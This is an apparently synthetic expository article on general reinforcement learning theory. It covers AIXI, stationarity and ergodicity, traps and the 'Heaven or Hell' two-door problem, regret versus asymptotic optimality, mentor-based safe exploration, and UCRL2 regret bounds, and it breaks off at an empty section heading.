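# General agents without stationarity or ergodicity: what can and cannot be learned

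## Agents, environments and the assumptions that make learning possible

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn to act by trial and error. An agent takes an action, observes what happens and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. It does not know beforehand how its environment works. Many theorems show that such an agent will eventually act well, but most of them assume that the environment's rules stay the same and that the agent can recover from any mistake. General reinforcement learning drops both assumptions. Its best-known agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000 and which treats every environment that a computer could simulate as possible. Much of the later work is about what AIXI and related agents cannot do.

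### Histories, policies and values

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, divides time into steps. At step $t$ the agent chooses an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t} = a_1e_1\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ contains all actions and percepts before step $t$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each next action after each possible history. An environment $\mu$ gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the agent's latest action. The agent does not know which environment it is in, but it has an environment class $\mathcal{M}$, a finite or countably infinite set of candidates that the theory assumes includes the true one.

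Since the rewards go on forever, their plain sum may be infinite, and the usual cure is to count later rewards for less. With geometric discounting, a reward $k$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^k$ for some fixed $\gamma$ below 1. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write the value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$ after a given history as

$$V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu\big[\,r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \,\big|\, h_{<t}\big].$$

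With $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so multiplying by $1-\gamma = 0.1$ keeps the value between 0 and 1, and a reward of 1 at every step has value 1. The optimal value $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$ is the highest value any policy can achieve from that history onwards.

The effective horizon is the smallest number of initial steps that carry all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total discount weight. For geometric discounting, it is the smallest $H$ with $\gamma^H \le \varepsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first 22 steps carry 90% of the weight and the first 44 carry 99%, so the agent is nearly indifferent to anything that happens fifty steps from now. A path with $n$ steps of reward 0 followed by reward 1 forever is worth $0.9^n$. The agent prefers this path to a steady reward of ½ when $n$ is 6 (0.531), but not when $n$ is 7 (0.478).

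Geometric discounting gives the agent the same horizon at every age. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, also allow other discounts, partly on the grounds that people tend to become less short-sighted as they grow older. If the reward at step $t$ has weight $1/(t(t+1))$, the weights from step $t$ onwards add up to $1/t$, and the first $9t$ steps carry 90% of that total. By this measure, the horizon is 900 steps at age 100 and 9,000 at age 1,000. Some guarantees hold for only one kind of horizon, constant or growing.

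### Rules that change and mistakes that last

So far, the next percept may depend on the past in any way. The usual restriction is the Markov property, under which the agent sees the environment's state, and the next state and reward depend only on that state and the agent's action. Such an environment is called a Markov decision process (MDP). The simplest MDP, called a bandit after the slot machine, has a single state. The agent repeatedly picks one of several arms, each of which gives a reward with a probability the agent does not know.

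An MDP is stationary if its transition and reward probabilities do not change with time. It is communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from one to the other. A trap is a low-reward part of the environment that no action leads out of. An MDP can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others, but they are easy to confuse because textbook MDPs tend to be stationary, communicating and free of traps.

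An environment can contain a trap even if its rules never change. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points for a delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance on each trip that somebody destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip, and the safe route earns 80. But a robot that always goes direct completes only 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, for an average lifetime total of 8,910 points. A robot that takes the safe route passes that total on trip 112 and keeps earning. The environment is stationary, because the risk on the direct route is the same on every trip, but it is not communicating, because no policy leads from the wreck back to a working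 robot.

A bandit with two arms illustrates the opposite case. Arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and arm B with probability 0.2, and after step 1,000 these probabilities swap. There is no trap, because both arms are available at every step and a wrong pull loses 0.6 in expected reward with no further consequences. An agent can still do badly forever. Suppose it always picks the arm with the higher average reward so far, and before the swap it has pulled A nearly every time and estimated B's average at 0.2. After the swap, A's average falls towards 0.2 but, apart from chance fluctuations, stays above it. The agent may therefore never go back to B, losing an average of 0.6 per step.

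The main reason to distinguish the two failures is that their remedies conflict. An agent should retest options it has dismissed if the rules can change, but testing can destroy it if the environment contains traps.

The word "ergodic" is confusing here because it has at least three meanings. In statistics, a process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many parallel runs. Baumann and colleagues illustrate how this can fail with a coin game in which heads adds 50% to a player's wealth and tails takes away 40%. Average wealth over many players grows by 5% per round, but one win and one loss together multiply wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, so the typical player loses about 5% per round. A Markov chain is ergodic if it can get from every state to every other and does not run in a fixed cycle. For MDPs, where an agent chooses actions, Leike's definition requires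 that every policy gets from any state to any other in finite expected time. This requirement is so strong that it rules out an environment in which a robot has the option of standing still forever.

Being communicating is a much weaker condition, since it requires only one suitable policy for each pair of states. Leike calls this "weakly communicating", but in the standard classification, used in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026), that phrase covers a somewhat larger class, which also allows states that the process eventually leaves for good under every policy. In papers on general agents, "non-ergodic" nearly always means that some mistakes are permanent, and the word is used that way below.

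Recent theory about general agents still relies on these conditions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who can query an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals can reconstruct an approximate model of its environment from the answers. The proof assumes that the environment is finite, communicating and stationary. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise and to partially observed environments.

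### A changing rule is a fixed rule with a longer memory

Whether a bandit counts as stationary can depend on how it is described. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023), in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, describe an arm whose success probability is set to 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss at every step. The arm can be described as having a success probability that keeps changing or as always paying out with probability 1/2, and no amount of playing will distinguish the two descriptions. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) adds that the bandit literature uses "nonstationary" for hidden states that change, even where probability theory would call the process of change itself stationary.

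The ambiguity disappears in the general set-up because an environment is a function of the whole history, and the length of the history gives the time. The bandit that swaps its arms after step 1,000 is a single fixed rule under which arm A gives a reward with probability 0.8 if the history is shorter than 1,000 steps, and with probability 0.2 otherwise. The general theory can therefore drop the stationarity assumption by including such rules in the environment class, without adding anything to its definitions.

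The difficulty returns because an agent that allows for a swap at step 1,000 should presumably allow for one at any other step too. The class then contains infinitely many environments that behave identically up to the present and differ later. A thousand uneventful steps rule out some of the early swaps but none of the later ones. In a finite class of deterministic environments, the surprises must end because each one removes at least one candidate, but this counting argument does not apply to an infinite class.

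Any environment becomes a stationary MDP if we treat the whole history as the state. But histories only get longer, so the agent never visits the same state twice, and the resulting MDP is by definition never communicating. Redefining the state this way moves the problem from the stationarity assumption to the communicating assumption. It also shows that in general environments we should require that the agent can get back to a comparable value, rather than to the same state.

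### Two benchmarks

To say that an agent learns, one needs something to compare it with. The standard comparison is regret. After $m$ steps, the regret of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ is

$$R_m(\pi,\mu) = \sup_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big],$$

that is, the expected total reward of the best policy for those $m$ steps minus that of the agent's own policy, with no discounting. An environment class is learnable if a single policy has $R_m/m \to 0$ in every member of it, so that the loss per step vanishes. The competitor $\pi'$ knows the rules of the environment but cannot foresee its dice. That restriction matters. Liu and colleagues set their coin-toss arm beside an arm that pays with probability 0.8, and measure an agent against an oracle that learns the result of each redraw in advance. The oracle earns 0.9 per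 step on average and no agent can earn more than 0.8, so even a perfect agent shows a loss of 0.1 per step forever.

Asymptotic optimality compares something else. Write

$$\Delta_t = V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$$

for the gap between the best value still attainable from the agent's own history and the value of what the agent is about to do. The policy is asymptotically optimal in a class if the gap vanishes in every environment of the class. There are three versions:

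- strong: $\Delta_t \to 0$ with probability 1;
- in mean: $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t] \to 0$;
- weak: $\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\Delta_k \to 0$ with probability 1.

The strong version implies the other two, neither of which implies the other. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of a policy that is weakly optimal but neither strongly optimal nor optimal in mean. One arm always gives a reward of 1, the other always gives 0, and the agent pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. By step 1,024 it has made 11 bad pulls, so its regret is only 11. But with $\gamma = 0.9$ the gap is at least 0.1 at every bad pull, however late, so the policy is not strongly optimal. Because nothing here is random, it is not optimal in mean either. It is weakly optimal because the gap averaged over all steps keeps shrinking,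 and is already only about 0.01 over the first 1,024.

A slightly different agent is optimal in mean but not strongly optimal. At each step $t$, it starts a pair of pulls on the bad arm with probability $1/t$. After the first pull it is committed to the second, so the gap is at least 0.1. Because the sum $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$ is infinite, the agent keeps starting new pairs forever, but the probability that it is midway through one at step $t$ tends to zero.

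Regret compares the agent with the best policy started at the beginning, whereas asymptotic optimality compares it with the best continuation from its current situation. Once the delivery robot is destroyed, no policy can earn anything, so the best attainable value and the robot's own value are both 0. With no gap between them, the robot counts as asymptotically optimal, even though its regret rises by 80 points for every trip that a robot on the safe route would have made. Lattimore and Hutter noticed this consequence when they introduced the strong and weak definitions, and thought it unavoidable for learning where mistakes can be permanent. Leike and colleagues wrote that the criterion gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps.

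The two benchmarks can disagree even when the agent knows the environment. Suppose that at the first step it must choose irreversibly between a reward of ½ forever and a reward of 1 for seven steps followed by 0 forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the seven good steps are worth $1 - 0.9^7 = 0.522$, more than the ½ from the first option, so the optimal policy chooses the second option, the trap. Its gap is zero at every step, but its regret after 1,000 steps is 493.

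If the discounting is well-behaved, asymptotic optimality in mean leads to vanishing loss per step in recoverable environments, where a late switch to the optimal policy regains nearly all the value. Without recoverability, a single irreversible choice between two doors is enough to make a class of environments unlearnable.

### Mixtures and AIXI

What should an agent do when it has a list of candidate environments and does not know which is the true one? The Bayesian answer is to give each candidate $\nu$ a positive weight $w_\nu$, with the weights adding up to 1, and to plan in the weighted average

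$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}),$$

where $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ is the probability that $\nu$ gives to a sequence of percepts if the agent takes the actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$. Experience shifts the weights. If two candidates start out equal, and an arm pays with probability 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other, then one payout moves the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, and a second payout moves them to about 0.94 and 0.06.

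The universal mixture takes in all computable environments. (Strictly, the class is a little larger and includes programs that may stop producing output.) It weights each one by $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so that an environment with a description ten bits longer gets roughly a thousandth of the weight. AIXI is the agent that maximises expected reward under this mixture. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes it in one line, for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps that has to choose its action at step $k$:

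$$a_k = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\Big[\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal computer, $q$ is a program for it, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would respond to the actions $a_1\dots a_m$ with exactly these observations and rewards, which excludes programs that contradict the past. The square bracket contains the reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima work backwards from the end of the agent's life, averaging over what the environment might do and picking the best action in reply. Nobody can compute this, because no algorithm can determine in general which programs produce a given output. Kim and Lee use discounting instead of a fixed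 lifetime, which gives a shorter definition of AIXI as the optimal policy for the environment $\xi$.

The formula contains no separate instruction to explore. An action that would reveal something useful scores higher because the later maxima are calculated using that information. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the trade-off between exploring and collecting reward as solved "automatically, or rather, implicitly". This is a fair description of the calculation, but the solution is only as good as the weights that go into it, and that caveat applies to all of AIXI's optimality theorems.

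### Why prediction is easier than action

The universal mixture began as a method of prediction. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in the 1960s for guessing the next symbol in a sequence, and it does this about as well as one could hope. The true environment $\mu$ is one of the terms in the sum, with weight $w_\mu$, so the mixture gives every sequence at least $w_\mu$ times its true probability. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total extra loss from not knowing $\mu$ is at most $\log_2(1/w_\mu)$ bits, however long the sequence runs. If the weight is 1/1,024, the bound is ten bits. Because the total is finite, the mixture must in the long run predict nearly as well as a predictor that knows $\mu$. The argument requires only that the mixture include the true environment, which need not be stationary or have communicating states.

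Part of this carries over to agents. Leike shows that for any fixed policy $\pi$, the mixture's estimate of the policy's value converges to the true value, $V^\pi_\xi(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0$ with probability 1, along the histories that $\pi$ itself produces. The agent therefore learns the value of its own behaviour, but it is not guaranteed to learn anything about behaviour it never tries.

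Suppose arm A is known to give a reward of ½ every time, while arm B gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns weight $p$ to the case where B gives 1. One pull of B reveals which case holds. With $\gamma = 0.9$, trying B once and then staying with the better arm is worth $p + 0.45(1-p)$, which exceeds ½ only if $p$ is above 1/11. If $p$ is lower, the agent that is optimal under its mixture pulls A forever. Its predictions are all correct and its weights never change, but if B gives 1, the agent misses half the attainable reward at every step.

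In passive prediction this cannot happen, because the next symbol arrives whatever the predictor has guessed, and the predictor can use it to test every hypothesis at once. An agent gets evidence only about the actions it takes, and gathering that evidence may harm its future prospects. Hutter gives the example that taking an umbrella does not affect the weather, whereas a patient may die from the wrong treatment. He had conjectured that AIXI would still be weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it is not.

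## One irreversible choice between two unknown outcomes

The standard example of an unlearnable class is a choice between two doors. The agent opens one door at the first step, and no later action has any effect. One door leads to reward 1 at every step from then on, and the other leads to reward 0. The class contains two environments, $\mu_1$, where door 1 leads to reward 1, and $\mu_2$, where door 2 does.

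### Why no policy does well in both environments

Before the first step the history is empty. The agent therefore has the same information in both environments, and any policy opens door 1 with the same probability $p$ in both. Over $T$ steps, the best informed policy earns $T$. The agent earns $pT$ on average in $\mu_1$ and $(1-p)T$ in $\mu_2$, so its regret is

$$R_T(\pi,\mu_1) = (1-p)\,T, \qquad R_T(\pi,\mu_2) = p\,T.$$

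The two expected regrets add up to $T$ for every $p$, so the larger is at least $T/2$. An agent that opens door 1 with probability 0.9 has an expected regret of 100 after 1,000 steps in $\mu_1$ and 900 in $\mu_2$. Tossing a fair coin gives 500 in both. Randomising can reduce the worst case from $T$ to $T/2$ but no further, so the worst-case average regret per step is at least ½ however large $T$ is. With ten doors, only one of which is good, the agent must open some door with probability at most 1/10. If that door is the good one, the expected regret is at least $0.9\,T$.

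More computing power does not help either. The argument holds however the agent calculates $p$, even if no computer could run its policy. It assumes only that the agent must act before it has any evidence.

The agent learns which environment it is in from the first reward. If it is Bayesian and started with equal weights, they become 1 and 0. Prediction is nearly trivial in this class, since the bound from the previous section limits the total extra loss to $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. Acting would be easy too if both doors stayed available at every step, because the agent could try door 1, switch if the reward was 0, and lose at most one unit of reward in total.

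Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses a variant in which the danger continues after the first step. One action gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it is, the other sends it permanently to a state with reward 0, and the two environments differ in which action is which. An agent that survives its first step knows which action is safe, but must keep choosing it. If it explores by picking one of the two actions at random on 1% of steps, it has a 0.5% chance of ruin at each step, and its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is $0.995^{1000}$, or about 0.7%. Kosoy points out that learning algorithms with this kind of random exploration eventually enter every trap they encounter.

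### Every policy is asymptotically optimal after the first step

By contrast, every policy for the two doors is asymptotically optimal in the strong, weak and in-mean senses, even one that opens the bad door with certainty. At the first step, the gap between the best attainable value and the agent's value is $1-p$ in $\mu_1$ and $p$ in $\mu_2$. From the second step on, the gap is zero, because every policy has value 1 behind the good door and value 0 behind the bad door.

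In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2007) defends counting the wrong door as one wrong decision instead of the loss of all future reward. He considers this fairer because the agent had too little information to decide correctly. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object that this standard counts an agent in hell as a success. They argue that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

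The two positions address different questions. Hutter is right that the agent is blameless, since no other agent could have chosen better on the same evidence. But someone deciding whether to deploy an agent where it could face the two doors wants to know how much it might lose, and it might lose everything.

### A third option that pays a half

Asymptotic optimality has been easy to satisfy so far, but it becomes demanding once the agent can decline to choose. Suppose the agent may also wait at any step before it opens a door. Waiting gives a reward of ½ and leaves both doors available, but the agent learns nothing about them.

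| Policy | Expected regret after 1,000 steps in $\mu_1$ | In $\mu_2$ | Asymptotically optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait forever | 500 | 500 | No |
| Open door 1 at once | 0 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Toss a coin and open a door at once | 500 | 500 | Yes |
| Wait 100 steps, then open door 1 | 50 | 950 | Yes |

The two regrets add up to 1,000 in every row. Waiting earns ½ per step in each environment, and a step behind a door earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so every policy earns a total of 1 per step across the two. The option to wait therefore cannot bring the worst-case regret below $T/2$. It does make the outcome certain, since an agent that always waits gets half the reward, while one that chooses a door by coin toss gets all or nothing.

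The agent that waits forever is not asymptotically optimal. While the doors are shut, the best attainable value is 1 in both environments, because an agent that knew which door was good would open it immediately. Waiting forever has value ½, so the gap is ½ at every step.

No form of caution avoids this. As long as the agent has not opened a door, its values in the two environments add up to 1, by the same count as before, while the best attainable values add up to 2. The gaps between its values and the best attainable ones therefore add up to 1, so they cannot both shrink to zero. Since waiting looks the same in both environments, an agent that might wait forever in one might also do so in the other. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore eventually open a door with probability 1, and in at least one of the two environments it has a chance of ½ or more of choosing the trap. Leike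 credits the philosopher Toby Ord with this formulation of the general dilemma: either the agent falls into a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal.

The definition sets no deadline. An agent that waits a million steps before opening a door still satisfies it, because a finite delay does not affect the limit.

Now add an environment $\mu_3$ in which both doors lead to reward 0. While the agent waits, $\mu_3$ looks the same as $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, so an agent that is certain to open a door in those two is also certain to open one in $\mu_3$, where it then loses a reward of ½ per step forever. This holds even if $\mu_3$ is by far the most plausible of the three, because asymptotic optimality applies to every environment in the class, whatever its weight. A later theorem that asymptotically optimal agents try everything rests on the same reasoning.

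### When a Bayesian agent declines

A Bayesian agent does use the weights. Let $w$ be the total weight of the environments in which a particular door is the good one. Waiting $n$ steps and then opening that door is worth

$$\tfrac12\,(1-\gamma^n) + \gamma^n w,$$

which is an average of ½ and $w$. If $w$ is above ½, the agent does best with $n = 0$ and opens the door at once. If $w$ is below ½ for both doors, it does best never to open either. Waiting a while and then gambling is never better than both of these, since waiting brings no information.

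In the class that contains only $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the two weights add up to 1, so at least one is ½ or more and the agent never strictly prefers to wait. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, it accepts a 49% chance of losing all future reward to raise its expected value by 0.01. It strictly prefers to wait only if it gives enough weight to the bad case, $\mu_3$. With weights of 0.4 for $\mu_1$, 0.4 for $\mu_2$ and 0.2 for $\mu_3$, waiting is worth 0.5 and each door is worth 0.4. The agent therefore waits forever and, as with the untried arm in the previous section, never learns what either door leads to.

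The discount factor cancels out of this calculation. It mattered for the untried arm because the agent could abandon that arm after one pull. The threshold there is $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$, which falls from 1/11 for $\gamma = 0.9$ to 1/101 for $\gamma = 0.99$. A patient agent explores readily when a mistake lasts only one step, because it has a long future in which to use what it finds. When a mistake is permanent, the possible loss lasts as long as the possible gain, so patience does not change the threshold.

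The decision therefore depends on the agent's prior weights. If it weights $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ by program length and one program is a single bit shorter, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the agent opens the door that is better in the environment with the shorter program. Which program is shorter depends on the choice of universal computer. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a more extreme example, a universal mixture that assigns a weight of at least 0.999 to an environment in which one first action leads to heaven and the other to hell. Under this mixture, every policy that chooses its first action deterministically has a value above 0.999 or below 0.001. The mixture still includes all computable environments, so it is as universal as any other.

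### From HeavenHell to "Heaven or Hell"

The example is as old as AIXI. Hutter's 2000 technical report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, includes it and concludes that no single system can perform well in both environments. Section 5.3.2 of his 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also includes it, and Leike and colleagues cite the book for the fact that worst-case regret in general environments is linear. The 2007 text calls it the HeavenHell example.

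Hutter wanted to know what one could reasonably ask of a universal agent. He first considered asking for a policy whose total reward falls short of the best possible by only a lower-order amount in every environment. The two-door example shows that no agent, including AIXI, can meet this standard. He concluded that one should ask for it only in narrower classes of environments, such as prediction tasks, where the agent's output does not influence what happens next. He also argued that failing at a task no policy can solve does not count against AIXI.

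He paired the doors with a second example, in which one action out of $N$ always gives reward 1 and all others give 0. With 1,024 actions, an agent may fail 1,023 times before it finds the right one. A predictor that gives the true environment a weight of 1/1,024 loses at most ten bits, so even here an agent can lose far more than a predictor. But the agent stops failing once it finds the right action, so its regret stays below 1,024 however long it runs, and the class is learnable. The two-door environments are much simpler to describe, yet an agent's loss in them has no upper limit. A bound that depends only on the environment's complexity, like the one for prediction, therefore cannot guarantee that an agent will perform well.

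Plaut and colleagues call the example the "Heaven or Hell" problem and use it to explain why learning in MDPs needs a further assumption. An unexplored action might lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither ignore it nor risk trying it. They measure regret against a mentor who starts from the same state. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent to hell, the regret is $T-1$, one less than above, because their rewards don't differ until the second step.

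### Assumptions that escape the problem

Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions in earlier work into three families. The first makes every error recoverable, in one of three ways:

- **Resets:** Something periodically returns the agent to its starting state, so a wrong door costs at most the rest of one episode.
- **A communicating MDP:** Some sequence of actions leads from hell back to the doors, so a wrong choice costs only the time it takes to return.
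- **Regret relative to earlier errors:** The comparison policy starts from whatever state the agent has reached, so an agent already in hell has nothing further to lose.

The second family gives the agent prior knowledge:

- **A known safety constraint:** The agent knows from the start exactly which actions cause a catastrophe.
- **A known safe policy:** The agent starts with one policy that is entirely safe, and periodic resets allow it to learn from there.

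The third family has a single member:

- **External help:** The agent can ask a mentor what to do before it takes a risk.

With resets every ten steps, an agent facing the two doors loses at most ten units of reward, because it opens the other door in the second episode. Measuring regret relative to earlier errors, by contrast, changes only the score and leaves the agent in hell. Plaut and colleagues class asymptotic optimality as a solution of this second kind. That fits the two-door example, where an agent can meet the criterion despite a bad outcome, but the three-option example is worse because an agent must risk the bad outcome to meet the criterion.

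Kosoy argues that where traps exist, only prior knowledge about the environment can solve the problem, and treats human help as a way to supply it. People have the relevant knowledge for any task they can do themselves, but much of it is intuitive and hard to write as a formal constraint. An advisor can pass it on one decision at a time. For the two doors, one answer from an advisor who knows the good door reduces worst-case regret from at least $T/2$ to zero. Plaut and colleagues do not claim that their method is immune to the problem, and they offer a mentor as a practical alternative when resets are unavailable and some actions are irreversible. The agent still has to recognise which decisions to ask about, and algorithms that use a mentor differ mainly in how they do this.

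## Finite environments in which every mistake can be undone

In a finite communicating MDP, an agent that makes a mistake can always return to the state it was in before. This property is enough to prove how much reward an agent must lose before it acts well.

### The diameter

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure the time needed to undo a mistake by the diameter of the MDP. For any two states $s$ and $s'$, some policy gets from $s$ to $s'$ in the fewest steps on average. The diameter is the largest of these averages,

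$$D = \max_{s \ne s'}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\tau^{\pi}_{s \to s'}\big],$$

where $\tau^{\pi}_{s \to s'}$ is the number of steps that $\pi$ takes to reach $s'$ from $s$. In a corridor of ten rooms, where each action moves the agent one room to the left or right, $D$ is 9. If every move fails half the time and leaves the agent where it was, $D$ is 18. A finite MDP is communicating exactly when $D$ is finite.

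With a finite diameter, the highest long-run average reward $\rho^*$ is the same from every starting state, because an agent that starts in a bad state can move to a better one and the trip does not affect the long-run average. Theorists therefore usually measure regret after $T$ steps as $T\rho^*$ minus the reward the agent collected. This differs from the earlier definition of regret by at most order $D$.

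### UCRL2 and optimism

Jaksch and colleagues' algorithm, UCRL2, explores by acting as if the environment were as good as the evidence allows. It sees the current state and knows the number of states $S$ and of actions $A$, but not the rewards or the transition probabilities. It works in episodes of varying length:

1. For each state and action, it estimates the mean reward and the probabilities of the next states from what has happened so far.
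2. It puts a margin of error around each estimate. The margin shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state, and is wide enough to contain the truth with high probability.
3. Among all MDPs within the margins, it finds one with nearly the highest achievable average reward, together with a policy that achieves it.
4. It follows this policy until the count $N$ for some state and action has doubled, and then goes back to step 1.

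A modified form of ordinary planning can carry out step 3, even though there are infinitely many MDPs to consider. For each action, the algorithm moves as much probability as the margin allows from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one.

The margins start out very wide. With ten states, ten actions and an allowed failure probability $\delta$ of 0.05, an action the agent has tried 100 times by step 10,000 still has a margin of 0.78 on a reward between 0 and 1. The agent therefore treats a little-tried action as excellent, and tries it, until the data rule that out. Each time, it either earns the reward it expected or gets data that narrow the margin. The same rule would make the agent open one of the two doors immediately.

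The proof uses the diameter $D$ only once, to bound how much states can differ in value. If the true MDP lies within the margins, the optimistic average reward is at least about $\rho^*$, so the agent's regret is at most the amount by which its reward falls short of the optimistic forecast. Most of this shortfall comes from errors in the transition probabilities, which matter only to the extent that states differ in value. Two states can differ by at most $D$ units of reward, because the agent could travel from the worse state to the better one in $D$ steps on average, losing at most one unit per step. An error of size $\varepsilon$ therefore adds at most about $\varepsilon D$ to the shortfall per step.

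It remains to add up the errors. After $N$ tries, the margin on the transition probabilities is of order $\sqrt{S/N}$, and the sum $1 + 1/\sqrt2 + \dots + 1/\sqrt N$ is about $2\sqrt N$. The $T$ steps are divided among $SA$ pairs of state and action, and the total is largest when they are divided equally, which makes it of order $\sqrt S\cdot\sqrt{SAT} = S\sqrt{AT}$. Multiplying by $D$ and keeping track of constants, Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

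$$\text{regret after } T \text{ steps} \;\le\; 34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\ln(T/\delta)}.$$

Since this bound grows more slowly than $T$, the loss per step goes to zero, and the communicating MDPs with given $S$ and $A$ form a learnable class. But the guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With ten states, ten actions, a diameter of 20 and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound stays above $T$ for the first 12 billion steps, and any agent satisfies it until then.

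### How much regret is unavoidable

No algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than $\sqrt{DSAT}$. Jaksch and colleagues show that for any algorithm there is an MDP in which its expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$, provided that $S$ and $A$ are at least 10, $D$ is at least $20\log_A S$ and $T$ is at least $DSA$. For the example above, this lower bound is about 670 units after a million steps.

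*Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) constructs an MDP that shows where each factor comes from. The MDP consists of $S/2$ blocks, each with a bad state that gives reward 0 and a good state that gives reward 1. The agent drops from the good state to the bad state with probability $p$ per step. In the bad state, three actions lead to neighbouring blocks, and the others lead to the good state with probability $p$. The exception is one special action in one block, which leads to the good state with probability $p+\varepsilon$. If $p$ is 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, an agent that uses the special action spends 60% of its time in the good state, and any other agent spends about 50%.

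To recognise the special action, the agent must try each of roughly $SA/2$ candidates about $p/\varepsilon^2$ times. If $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{pSA/T}$, then $T$ steps are too few. Without the special action, the agent loses about $\varepsilon/(4p)$ per step, which adds up to order $\sqrt{SAT/p}$. Since $D$ is about $2/p$, this is $\sqrt{DSAT}$ up to a constant. Shihab and colleagues raise that constant from 0.015 to between 0.0152 and 0.0291, depending on $S$, $A$, $D$ and $T$.

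### A slow escape

An MDP either is communicating or is not, but the amount of reward lost to a mistake varies continuously. Suppose a good state gives reward 1 and a bad state gives reward 0. In the good state, one of two actions keeps the agent there and the other moves it to the bad state, and the agent does not know which is which. In the bad state, every action returns the agent to the good state with probability $q$. The return takes $1/q$ steps on average, so $D = 1/q$. The table shows how much reward an agent that lives for 1,000 steps loses by taking one wrong action at the start.

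| $q$ | Diameter | Expected steps in the bad state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 632 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 952 |
| 0 | infinite | 1,000 |

Only the last row has a trap, but the row above it is nearly as bad for this agent. If $q = 1/T$, the agent loses about 63% of its life to one wrong action, whatever $T$ is. It has no information when it picks its first action, so in one of the two versions of the environment that action is wrong with probability at least ½, and the expected loss is at least $0.3\,T$.

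The general bounds behave in the same way. $\sqrt{DSAT}$ reaches $T$ when $D = T/(SA)$, the largest diameter that Jaksch and colleagues' lower bound covers, and the bound there gives a linear loss of $0.015\,T$. Their upper bound exceeds $T$ at a much smaller diameter, of order $\sqrt T$. A finite diameter therefore protects an agent only if it is small compared with the agent's lifetime.

*Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026), a paper on how many samples one needs to find a good policy, gives the example of a state with $A$ actions, each of which leaves the state with probability at most $1/(2An)$. With $n$ samples of each action, the data will more likely than not contain no escape. The state will then look exactly like a trap, however carefully one analyzes the data.

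### States that the agent cannot reach

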